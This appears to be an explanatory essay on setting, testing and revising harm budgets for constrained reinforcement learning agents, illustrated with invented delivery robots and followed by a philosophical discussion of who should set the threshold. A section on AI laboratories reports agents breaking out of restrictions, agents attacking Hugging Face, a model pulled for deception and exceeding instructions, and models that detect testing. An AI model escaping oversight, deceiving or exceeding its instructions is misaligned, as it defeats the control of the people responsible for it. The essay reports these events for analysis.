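This equivalence assumes that the learned costs can take any value. In Gaurav and colleagues' experiments, a neural network gave each action a cost between 0 and 1. When β rose from 0.99 to 5.99, costs already near 1 couldn't grow sixfold to match. This helps explain why the high costs spread to more actions.

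Their proof also reveals a more serious ambiguity. It uses a cost function proportional to the reward:

$$\hat c(s,a)=\frac{\beta\,r(s,a)}{J_r(\pi_E)}.$$

With this function, the expert's total cost is exactly β, and any policy that earns more reward exceeds the limit. The function can therefore explain any expert's behaviour without containing any information about harm. If a courier delivers only 20 parcels a day because of tiredness, the function would imply a rule against delivering 21. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that different constraints can explain the same behaviour, and that their method may not find the true one.

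The delivery company could avoid the problem of units by defining the cost as one per contact and estimating only the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that human couriers on the same streets touch a pedestrian on one delivery in 5,000, which would give an estimated limit of 0.0002 contacts per trip. This estimate assumes that the couriers could earn more by touching more people. If the fastest way to work also causes the fewest contacts, the company can conclude only that the couriers' limit is at least 0.0002, and it might be far higher.

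### Learning from labels on whole episodes

Demonstrations have to come from someone who already performs the task well. TraCeS (Low and Kumar, 2025) needs only labels that classify complete or partial episodes as safe or unsafe. It then estimates how much each step contributed to the label.

TraCeS gives each step t a score p_t between 0 and 1. The product of the scores is the estimated probability that the episode is safe. If one action reduces this probability from 0.8 to 0.4, its score is 0.5. Training then requires the average sum of log scores to be at least log d, where d is a target share of safe episodes and not a cost limit:

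$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log p_t\Big]\ge\log d.$$

Low and Kumar set d at 0.9, explaining that a value of 1 would make the agent too cautious. They therefore replace the unknown budget with another number the designer must choose.

The target of 0.9 also doesn't directly set the share of safe episodes, because the rule compares the average logarithm of the estimated probability of safety with log 0.9. Suppose 10% of episodes are unsafe, and the model estimates a probability of safety of 1 for the safe episodes and 0.001 for the others. The average probability is 0.9, which meets the target, but the average logarithm is −0.69, well below log 0.9, which is −0.11. Without discounting, the rule would permit only about 1.5% of episodes to be unsafe. Discounting loosens the rule by giving little weight to harm late in an episode. An operator would have to count the unsafe episodes to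 find out what level of safety the setting produces.

In tests on 12 simulated tasks, Low and Kumar used a script to label each episode according to a hidden budget of 25, the benchmark default. They report that the trained agents stayed within this budget on average in all 12 tasks. On seven of the eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the agents earned 79% to 99% as much reward as PPO with a multiplier, which had access to the true costs and budget, and on the eighth they earned more. The estimated probability of safety dropped once an episode's cost passed 25, so the model had recovered the hidden rule.

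This is good evidence that software can learn a consistent labeller's standard without access to the number behind it. A simpler model that estimated the costs and budget separately did much worse on some tasks, averaging a cost of 284 on one. Low and Kumar note that its estimates are ambiguous, because adding the same constant to the budget and the total cost leaves every prediction unchanged.

The true limit in these tests came from the script. If residents labelled the delivery robots' trips instead, the limit would come from their judgement of each trip. They would probably label any hard knock unsafe, but a label on a single trip can't show how often they would tolerate such trips. This approach would also require many labels. TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes per task in Safety Gymnasium, on top of its initial training data. At 0.0017 contacts per trip, only about eight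 of 5,000 trips would include any contact.

### Thresholds that an agent samples

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies agents that don't know the limit at first and estimate it during training. The constraint is a minimum safety score instead of a maximum cost. At every step, the agent receives a random sample of the threshold for its current state and action. It averages the samples from a window of recent episodes that lengthens as training continues.

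The agent can then add a margin of error to the estimate, for a cautious threshold, or subtract the margin, for a permissive one. If an episode has H steps and the agent has N samples for a particular state, action and step, the margin is

$$\min\left\{H,\;2H\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}}\right\},$$

where L is a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the problem and the length of training. With 100 steps per episode and L = 30, the agent needs 1.2 million samples to reduce the margin to 1. The formula allows for the worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller, but it shows how slowly the guaranteed precision improves.

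Zuo and He prove that the total lost reward and the total shortfall in safety both grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the total shortfall is about ten times as large, and the bound on the average shortfall per episode is about a tenth as large. Algorithms that know the threshold from the start have comparable guarantees. Zuo and He's guarantee still allows violations while the agent learns.

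The proof assumes that the samples average out to the correct threshold. Zuo and He give the example of a self-driving car that enters a country with different traffic laws. The car might read the speed limit from road signs, because a legislature or highway authority has already chosen it. Their other example is a new drug whose safe dose nobody knows. A trial can measure how often each dose causes side effects, but doctors and regulators must decide how many side effects are tolerable. Similarly, the delivery robots can observe contacts with pedestrians, but these observations are not samples of the acceptable number of contacts.

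### What skilled behaviour can show

Even a perfect estimate of an expert's limit could be unsuitable, because the expert may be taking risks with other people's safety. If a courier is paid per parcel, his behaviour shows how much risk he is willing to impose on pedestrians, not how much they would accept.

Some people also take risks because they have no better option. In the coal-mining data that Otway and Cohen reviewed, smaller mines generally paid less and had more accidents than larger ones. It would be wrong to conclude that miners in small mines preferred more danger for less money.

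When experts make mistakes in their demonstrations, Gaurav and colleagues expect their method to learn constraints under which those mistakes would be optimal. Random errors may do little damage. When the researchers made a simulated agent slip in a random direction 10% of the time, the error in the learned costs fell from 0.08 to 0.02, because the slips led the agent through more of the grid. When it slipped 50% of the time, the error was 0.08 again. Errors that experts share are more dangerous because collecting more data doesn't correct them. If most drivers follow the car in front too closely, recording more drivers will produce a more precise estimate of an unsafe gap.

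Inference is more useful for the parts of a skill that are hard to write down as rules. Gaurav and colleagues also learned a constraint on changing lanes from motorway recordings. It discouraged steering away from the target lane when the car was far from the lane's centre, but allowed movement in both directions close to the centre. A delivery company could learn how much room good couriers give a pushchair or a person with a white cane, and its robots would be more predictable if they left the same amount.

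The couriers' record can also show that a budget is too loose. At 0.0002 contacts per trip, couriers would touch 600 people over 3 million deliveries, compared with 5,000 under the company's budget of 0.0017, so the company could hardly claim that 5,000 contacts were unavoidable. But the couriers' rate would also be a poor budget, because robots trained to it would probably use all of it and touch twice as many people as the best robots the company can train.

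## Checking that the budget holds, and changing it

Training software can wrongly report that a policy meets its budget, because it averages over a limited number of episodes, usually in a simulator. The delivery company therefore has to test the finished robots against both the figure of 0.0017 contacts per trip and the tolerated death rate it came from.

### How many trips a test needs

Suppose each trip has the same independent probability p of a contact. The probability that n trips pass without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

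$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such tests would have included a contact, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. The table applies this bound to the invented fleet, which makes about 8,200 trips a day.

| What the company wants to show | Tolerated rate per trip | Trips needed with no event | Time for the whole fleet |
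|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts within the average budget | 1 in 600 | 1,800 | 5 hours |
| Contacts within the budget that protects the newspaper seller | 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 | 11 days |
| At most 5 serious injuries a year | 1 in 600,000 | 1.8 million | 7 months |
| At most one death in 20 years | 1 in 60 million | 180 million | 60 years |

Requiring 1,800 trips without a contact is a harsh test, because a robot well within the budget can still fail it by bad luck. A longer test that allows some contacts is fairer to good robots and just as strict with bad ones. For example, ten contacts in 10,200 trips give the same upper bound, 1 in 600, as none in 1,800.

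| True contact rate | Passes with no contact in 1,800 trips | Passes with up to 10 contacts in 10,200 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 600, exactly the budget | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,200 | 22% | 76% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 84% | Nearly 100% |

The company has to set the length of the test beforehand. If it repeats a failed 1,800-trip test until the robots pass, robots exactly at the budget have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The test trips must also resemble ordinary ones, since 1,800 trips on dry weekday mornings provide little evidence of how the robots perform on a wet Saturday.

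Every software update restarts the count, unless the company can show that the update doesn't affect how the robots drive. With monthly updates, each version makes about 250,000 trips. Even if none of them causes a serious injury, the upper bound is 36 serious injuries a year, compared with a tolerated five.

### When the rate is too low to test

A company won't test a fleet for 60 years before deciding whether to launch it, but it could simulate the trips. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of simulated robot tasks, the fastest of which run at about a million steps a second on a graphics processor. If a delivery trip took 1,000 steps at that speed, 180 million trips would take 50 hours, but the resulting death rate would apply only to simulated pedestrians.

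Another option is to test for precursors, events that precede the harm and happen more often. The company can measure the rate of contacts in an afternoon and multiply it by q, the probability that a contact is fatal. However, estimating q from its own records is no faster than measuring deaths directly. To show that q is below 1 in 100,000, it would need 300,000 contacts without a death, which takes 60 years at 5,000 contacts a year. It therefore has to estimate q from something else, such as impact tests with crash dummies or hospital records of people knocked down at walking pace, and justify the comparison.

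A margin protects against errors in that estimate. If the company uses the best robots it can train, which make 300 contacts a year, deaths stay within the tolerated rate as long as q is below 1 in 6,000. The true value of q could therefore be almost 17 times the company's estimate of 1 in 100,000. The margin doesn't cover the faulty update described earlier, which makes each contact much more dangerous.

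Even after using precursors and a margin, the company should still say that it has demonstrated the contact rate but only argued for the death rate. High-hazard industries set out such arguments in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the robots would have to list the tested contact rate, the source of q and the reasons for thinking that the robots kill people only through contact.

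### How often trained agents exceed their limits

Researchers have tested constrained algorithms on increasingly large sets of simulated tasks. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended OpenAI's Safety Gym and compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments. They point out that an agent can break its limit even with CPO, an algorithm designed to prevent this. CPO is guaranteed in theory to nearly meet the constraint at every update, but in practice it uses approximations that occasionally produce a bad update.

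Tomilin and colleagues report final costs for seven constrained methods and for ordinary PPO on eight kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. The cost limit was always 25 per episode. They trained each method ten times on each task and counted it as safe if its average cost was below the limit.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, out of 24 | Highest average cost on any task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 23 | 25.3 |
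| FOCOPS | 20 | 32.5 |
| PPOPID, with a faster-reacting multiplier | 19 | 26.5 |
| P3O, with a penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 29.0 |
| CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 36.3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost | 12 | 418.0 |
| PPOSauté, which tracks the remaining budget | 6 | 480.5 |
| PPO without a constraint | 3 | 1,244.7 |

The first five methods exceeded the limit in 27 of 120 cases, but in 20 of those the average cost was at most 27. A company could avoid most of these small excesses by training to a limit of 22 when it needs 25. The fixed penalty did much worse. A penalty of 1 gave an average cost of 0.4 on one task and 418 on another, which supports the earlier argument that designers can't know the right penalty beforehand.

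PPO with a multiplier has the best safety record here, but it often earned less reward. On the easiest version of the block-pushing task, it earned 26.6, while FOCOPS earned 64.3 and also stayed within the limit.

These averages are less precise than they look. Results vary between training runs because each starts from a different random seed. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for a method's final score extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the three happened to agree. Costs of 24.9 and 25.1 are therefore the same result for most purposes, although only the first counts as safe under the benchmark.

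An average over ten seeds also covers ten different policies, but the delivery company will install only one. If nine of the policies have a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 60, the average is 24. The company therefore has to test the policy it intends to use.

### From the simulator to the pavement

A policy that meets its limit in a simulator may exceed it outside, because small errors in the simulator add up over an episode. Suppose that, at every step, the simulator misjudges the probability of any outcome by at most ε. After t steps, the simulated and real situations can differ in probability by up to tε. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and the episode has H steps, the total error in expected cost is at most

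$$\big|J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_c^{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big|\le\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

For a 1,000-step episode and an ε of just 0.0001, the bound is about 50, twice the usual benchmark limit. The real error is often far smaller, because many of the simulator's inaccuracies cancel out or don't affect cost. But the formula can't certify a limit for a long task unless the simulator is almost perfect.

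Training also makes errors in the simulator more harmful. The multiplier penalises simulated cost, so training favours behaviour whose cost the simulator underestimates. If simulated pedestrians always step aside for robots, the robots will learn to drive straight at people. Their contact rate will be 0.0017 in the simulator and may be many times that in the town. If a policy uses its whole budget in the simulator, even a small underestimate will put it over budget in the town.

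Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on nearly the same task in their own simulator and in Safety-Gymnasium's, which handle contacts between objects differently. In both, the robots' cost settled around the limit of 25. This suggests the training method works in either simulator, but they trained a separate robot in each and didn't test whether a robot trained in one would stay within the limit in the other. The delivery company needs to test its trained robots outside the simulator. It could run them on a closed course or with a person walking beside each one, compare the contact rate with the simulator's prediction, and divide the training limit by the ratio of actual to predicted contacts. If the robots make three times as many contacts as predicted, the company would train to a third of the budget and test again, because the new policy may exploit different errors in the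 simulator.

### Harm while learning

If the delivery robots train on real pavements, the contacts they cause while learning also count against the budget. Suppose they start at 0.05 contacts per trip and improve steadily to 0.0017 after 20,000 trips (invented figures). They average about 0.026 contacts per trip, so training causes about 520 contacts, a tenth of the 5,000 that the budget allows in a year. Robots already at the limit would have caused 33 over the same number of trips. If the company trained a new policy from scratch ten times a year, training would use up the whole allowance and leave none for the finished robots.

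The company could budget for this by subtracting the expected training contacts from the yearly total. That leaves 4,480 contacts for the other 2.98 million trips, or 0.0015 per trip. The company would also have to decide who takes part, since residents of the district where the robots train would bear nearly all the extra contacts.

Tomilin and colleagues measure this kind of harm as the average excess over the limit during training, divided by the limit:

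$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat J_c(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt.$$

Here T₀ and T₁ are the start and end of training. A value of 0 means the agent never exceeded its limit, and the value for the delivery robots in this example is 14.5. Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on the easiest version of each task. When a simulated humanoid had to run under a speed limit, three of the four methods exceeded the cost limit during training, but all four met it at the end. P3O's average excess on this task was larger than the budget. PPOPID exceeded the limit by less than PPO with an ordinary multiplier on every task where either exceeded it. An ordinary multiplier responds to excess cost that has built up over many updates, whereas PPOPID also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing.

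Ray and colleagues use a simpler measure, the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. The delivery robots' cost rate is 0.026 per trip after 20,000 trips. If they continue training at the limit until they have made a million trips, the rate falls to 0.0022, even though the contacts from the first few days still happened. A company should therefore report total contacts along with the rate.

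Neither measure distinguishes between many brief violations and one long one. In 2024 researchers proposed a metric that does, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, which is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. A robot that brushes against 20 people for one step each scores 1, and a robot that pushes one person along for 20 steps scores 20, although both have a total cost of 20. The metric is useful alongside the total but is a poor replacement for it, because a robot that brushes against 200 people for one step each also scores 1.

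### How AI laboratories decided when to resume

Companies that train large AI models had to make similar decisions in 2026, after agents in training and testing broke out of their restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a long-running model after the model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't covered. The company built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access.

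After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run while OpenAI gathered more evidence from smaller runs. The post includes numbers for alert response and monitoring, but none of them is a tolerated rate of harm. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm, and monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

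OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, says that a second team member writes a dissenting report on each safety case, every senior reviewer can veto the run, and an unanswered priority alert pauses it automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should set blocking thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested. Neither account mentions a budget for harm. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the decision at each stage as a judgement about whether the combined protections are sufficient.

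OpenAI did compare a new model with its predecessor. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than the earlier model and more inclined to exceed its instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This comparison resembles the French railway rule and has the same weakness, because the earlier model may not have been acceptable either.

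InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed numerical limits on how capable models may become, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a limit could trigger extra checks, but it doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories.

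Alerts and test scores, like the impact scores discussed earlier, have no known link to an amount of harm. That is a good reason to leave out a precise harm budget, which could be spurious. But without any threshold set beforehand, an outsider can't tell which results would have kept the training paused.

### Changing the limit after training

A budget per trip goes out of date when the fleet grows. The simplest response is to retrain with a new budget. Tomilin and colleagues trained with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and PPO with a multiplier adapted to each limit. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it, which is consistent with the concave curve described earlier.

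Retraining takes time and may cause contacts of its own. Starting from an existing policy can help, but not reliably. Tomilin and colleagues took agents trained with no limit and trained them further with a limit of 25. This improved results for a walking robot, but on a task that required a robot arm to reach past hazards, every method except FOCOPS ended above the limit. A company that lets its robots learn quickly without a limit and adds one later might find that they still exceed it.

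Some methods give the policy the budget as an input, so that an operator can change the number without retraining. The policy then chooses an action from the current situation and the remaining budget b. During training, the software varies the starting budget and updates it after each step:

$$b_{t+1}=b_t-c_t.$$

PPOSauté tracks a remaining budget in this way, with discounting, but it kept within the limit on only six of Tomilin and colleagues' 24 tasks. On one navigation task, raising its discount setting from 0.95 to 0.999 cut its cost from 99.8 to 0.2 and its reward from 36.9 to −0.6. Tomilin and colleagues didn't test whether PPOSauté could switch between budgets, but their results show that an agent can receive its budget as an input and still exceed it.

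The subtraction doesn't suit the delivery robots, because a single contact has a cost of 600 times the budget for a trip. For rare events, the agent has to track expected cost instead. At each step it chooses an action and how much expected cost it may still incur afterwards, and training keeps the average of those amounts within the original budget. The operator would still have to test the policy at each new setting, particularly at budgets lower than any used in training.

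Offline methods learn from records of past trips, so training causes no new contacts. In one design, the software labels each recorded trip with its total reward and cost and learns to predict the actions from those labels. The operator then requests a trip with a high reward and a chosen cost. This works best when cost depends mainly on what the agent does. When cost depends on luck, the cost label is a poor measure of how safely the agent acted. At 0.0017 contacts per trip, more than 99.8% of the records have a cost of zero, including every reckless trip that happened to cause no contact. A request for zero cost would therefore reproduce roughly the average behaviour in the records.

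Another offline design trains several policies, from bold to cautious, and estimates the future reward and cost of each. At every step, the robot follows the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost fits the remaining budget. The operator can change the budget at any time, but choosing the right policy depends on accurate cost estimates. A million recorded trips would contain about 1,700 contacts, and perhaps none in the situations the cautious policies would lead to.

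### Calibrating a guard to a chosen harm rate

Conformal calibration leaves the policy alone and adjusts a guard that can overrule it. Suppose a robot stops whenever its predicted chance of a contact exceeds a threshold τ. The company takes n recorded trips and works out which of them would have ended in a contact at each possible threshold. Let L_i(τ) be 1 if trip i would have done so and 0 otherwise. For a chosen harm rate ρ, the company picks the highest τ such that

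$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)}{n+1}\le\rho.$$

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next trip as one that ends in a contact. If a stricter guard never adds contacts, and if the trips are exchangeable, the probability of a contact on the next trip is at most ρ. Exchangeable means that the n recorded trips and the next one would be equally likely to occur in any order. The bound holds even if the predictions are inaccurate, but a poor predictor leads to a stricter threshold and more unnecessary stops.

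For ρ = 1/600, the company needs at least 599 trips, and none of them may end in a contact at the chosen threshold. This is fewer than the 1,800 trips required earlier because the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds only on average over the sets of calibration trips that the company might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a guard that is too loose. The upper bound of 3/n, which gave the figure of 1,800, provides 95% confidence about the robots actually tested. Conformal calibration doesn't make the death rate testable either, since the test would need 60 million trips, or 20 years of the fleet's operation.

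If the tolerated rate changes, the company can recalculate τ from the same records, provided it has enough of them. A tolerated rate of 1 in 6,000 requires at least 5,999 recorded trips.

The exchangeability assumption is hard to meet on a pavement. It fails when trips recorded in summer are used for trips in snow, or when the robots get an update or move to a new district. The guard can break it too, because pedestrians who learn that the robots always stop may start walking in front of them. The records also can't show how a trip would have continued after the robot stopped. For example, a robot that halts suddenly may trip the person behind it. The company should therefore record new trips with the guard switched on and recalibrate after any major change.

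The guarantee is also an average over all trips, so the harm rate on the street beside the school could still exceed ρ. The company could calibrate a separate threshold for each district, which would take at least 599 trips in each. None of this helps the company choose ρ, because the calculation works the same way whether ρ is 10% or 0.1%.

### Signs of a badly chosen limit

Training itself produces evidence that a limit is unsuitable, although the obvious response is often the wrong one.

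If the reward collapses, a designer should check the cost before loosening the limit. On the hardest version of one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a six-legged robot had to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. The five methods that adjust to the limit earned a reward of 0.1 or less, but their average cost was only 1.1 to 1.6, against a limit of 25. These agents had hardly used their budget, so a larger one might not have helped. Training on easier versions first or changing the algorithm's settings may work better. On the block-pushing task, reducing a general setting that restricts how much the policy can change per update raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. The cost stayed near 25, so the improvement did not require a higher limit, which would have allowed more harm.

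If the multiplier keeps growing, the agent's cost is still above the limit. To find the cause, the designer can train a policy to minimise cost alone. If even that policy exceeds 0.0017, this robot cannot meet the limit on these streets, and the company has to change the robot or the streets, or not operate. If it stays below 0.0017, the problem is in the training. Some software caps the penalty, which hides the warning. Tomilin and colleagues cap it at 50 for P3O and 100 for FOCOPS, and an agent whose penalty has reached the cap is in effect training with a fixed penalty and no limit.

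A limit that never binds leaves the multiplier at zero. On two of the easiest tasks, PPO without a constraint averaged costs of 15.0 and 20.2, so the limit of 25 had no effect. Such a limit can stay as a ceiling, but meeting it is not evidence that the constrained method works, and the designer should look for easy ways to reduce harm further. The limit may also start to bind later. SAC, another unconstrained algorithm, exceeded 25 on one of the same two tasks, so a company that removed a seemingly redundant limit could exceed it after changing its training method.

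Rare severe episodes are the easiest sign to miss, because the average can look fine. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each finished policy on 128 episodes, a reasonable number for comparing averages. But if one episode in 1,000 is disastrous, there is an 88% chance that none of the 128 will be. Lowering the average limit may not remove such episodes, since the agent can meet it by reducing cost elsewhere. These episodes require a limit on the tail of the cost distribution or on the severe event itself, and tests that deliberately create the conditions for it, such as a blocked camera or a child running out from behind a parked van.

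## Who should set the number

If a company's delivery robots complete 1,800 trips without touching anyone, the company can state with 95% confidence that they touch a pedestrian on at most one trip in 600. People still have to decide whether that rate is tolerable and whether 95% confidence is enough, and some will gain or lose more than others from the decision.

### Evidence and acceptance

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid such decisions. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical judgement. In Rudner's example, a manufacturer should demand much stronger evidence that a drug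 doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

Statisticians often choose error rates by convention. Rudner quotes a textbook that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual rates, with the caveat that there is "nothing sacred" about them. For the delivery robots, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% would lengthen the test from 1,800 trips to about 2,800. Robots exactly at the budget would then pass 1% of the time instead of 5%, which protects pedestrians. But robots that touch someone on only one trip in 10,000 would fail 24% of the time instead of 16%, so the company would reject more good robots.

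Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let the people who use the results decide what to do. Suppose a doctor wants a batch of polio vaccine for children and a vet wants the same batch for pet monkeys. The chance that it contains active virus might be low enough for the monkeys but too high for the children. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe would mislead one of them, but both can weigh a reported probability against what is at stake.

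Jeffrey uses the example of skating on a frozen lake. If p is the probability that the ice holds, B the value of an afternoon's skating and L the harm of falling in, skating is worthwhile when

$$pB>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{L}{B+L}.$$

If a dunking is as bad as the skating is good, the ice must be more likely than not to hold. If a dunking is ten times as bad, p must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. Measuring the ice helps the skater estimate p, but not B or L. The calculation is simpler for a skater than for the delivery company, because the same person enjoys the skating and risks the dunking.

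Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considers the objection one of the biggest difficulties for his view. It is especially serious for new machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes failure rates based on long experience from experts' estimates for a new type of component, which need updating much more often. The delivery company's figure of one death per 100,000 contacts is an estimate for a new machine. An engineer who reports it without adding that the true rate might be 1 in 10,000 has decided for everyone else that the possible error can be ignored.

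Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, adds that scientists make such judgements long before they report any result. She argues that inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, also arises when researchers choose a method, classify their data and interpret them. Her examples come from laboratory studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in animals, where researchers must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as a real effect. A stricter standard raises fewer false alarms but misses more real harms, and only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Officials who see only the conclusion can't correct for the standard the researchers chose.

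The same thing could happen in a test of the delivery robots. Suppose the company uses the longer test, which allows ten contacts in 10,200 trips. The cameras record nine clear contacts and four occasions when a robot may have brushed someone's coat. If the engineers count those four, the robots fail with 13 contacts. If not, the robots pass with nine, and the council may never hear about the other four.

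Douglas argues that scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence to demand, but not as evidence. For example, the company's need for revenue is no reason to think that the robots missed the coats.

Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good starting point, because it stops engineers from passing off a decision about acceptable harm as a measurement. But it works only if they disclose the judgements they made. Rudner likewise thought objectivity consists partly in being precise about one's value judgements. He wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

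### The company and the experts

A threshold is a value judgement, which leaves open who should make it. The delivery company has a strong practical claim because its engineers know the robots best and are likely to be the first to notice that retraining for speed has made each contact more dangerous. They can also act within hours if an update goes wrong.

However, the company collects the delivery fees while other people get hit, so it gains from almost any looser limit. Its best robots touch 300 people a year, which meets the budget for the average resident but not the one that would protect the newspaper seller outside the depot. If the company could choose between those budgets, it would have a reason to prefer the one for the average resident.

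Having conscientious engineers doesn't remove this conflict of interest. *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety* (Rae, Megone and colleagues, 2015) points out that the organisational and contractual limits on engineers' work may not match their ethical responsibility. A contractor who builds the robots' brakes may have no say in which streets the robots use. The company's speed and knowledge are good reasons to let it tighten the limit without asking anyone, but not to let it loosen the limit.

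Independent risk specialists would not earn delivery fees, and they could compare the robots with other hazards. If the town's road engineers will spend £2 million to prevent one death, but the company's original budget implies a value of £370,000, the specialists would probably notice the inconsistency.

Skill in measuring risks doesn't give someone the authority to impose them. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* lists considerations such as whether people accept a risk voluntarily, whether they are compensated and what advantages the activity brings. A toxicologist or a statistician has no special standing to decide how much those things matter. Chauncey Starr, who tried to infer acceptable risks from accident statistics, apparently agreed. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), he thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with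 quantifying the risk, and that giving experts the decision is a sign of an autocratic society.

Experts can also be wrong, and other people may reasonably take that into account. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* makes the point that, for a non-expert, the possibility of an expert's mistake may be the dominant part of the risk. Suppose the company's specialists expect 0.05 deaths a year from 5,000 contacts, but a resident thinks there is a 5% chance that contacts are 100 times as deadly as they believe. The resident should then expect

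$$0.95\times0.05+0.05\times5\approx0.3$$

deaths a year, six times the official figure, and about 84% of it comes from the possibility that the specialists are wrong. The resident may have misjudged the 5%, but the disagreement doesn't show that they misunderstand probability.

### Public bodies and the people exposed

Unlike the company and the specialists, a council or a national regulator can make every operator comply, divide one total among them and answer to voters or the courts for the result. In United States aviation, for example, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the Federal Aviation Administration, not each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

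Public bodies can be slow. HSE published its revised paper on tolerable risk in 1992, six years after Sir Frank Layfield recommended that it publish guidelines. A company that updates its robots every month would have released 72 versions in that time. A regulator may also depend so heavily on an industry for data and staff that it starts to see the industry's interests as its own, a problem known as regulatory capture.

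Even mature regulation can leave questions about consent unresolved. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection* (2001) lists seven ethical conflicts, including one between the consent of those affected and managers' decisions. It suggests that standards could better respect consent and due process, and could be more cautious about exposing workers to more radiation than the public.

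The people exposed to a risk have the strongest moral claim to set the number, because they bear the harm. But if each of them had to consent, any one of the town's 50,000 residents could stop the robots. Under the same rule, any resident could stop the buses and ambulances, which also put people at risk without their consent.

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, offers a way to take this claim seriously without giving everyone a veto. He starts from the position that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless a sufficiently strong reason overrides it. He argues that exposing someone to a risk can be permissible if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but most benefit from being able to drive.

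This is a stricter test than adding up costs and benefits, which could justify a high risk to the newspaper seller if enough customers got their parcels sooner. Under Hansson's criterion, the company would have to show that the arrangement benefits her too. If she met the robots 50 times as often as the average resident and never ordered anything, it would be hard to call the arrangement equitable. Sending most of the robots along another street would help, and offering her something in return might too.

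An important weakness of the criterion is that its result depends on how much the "system" includes. If the system covers only delivery robots, many residents may get nothing in return for the risk. If it covers all the risks and conveniences of modern life, nearly everyone benefits overall, and almost any single risk could be accepted. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, describes as philosophical sketches the attempts to determine which risks are acceptable in light of people's rights. Hansson's criterion is still useful for deciding who needs a better offer or more protection, but it doesn't produce a figure for d. Someone must also judge whether the system is equitable, and a company that profits from the system is poorly placed to do so.

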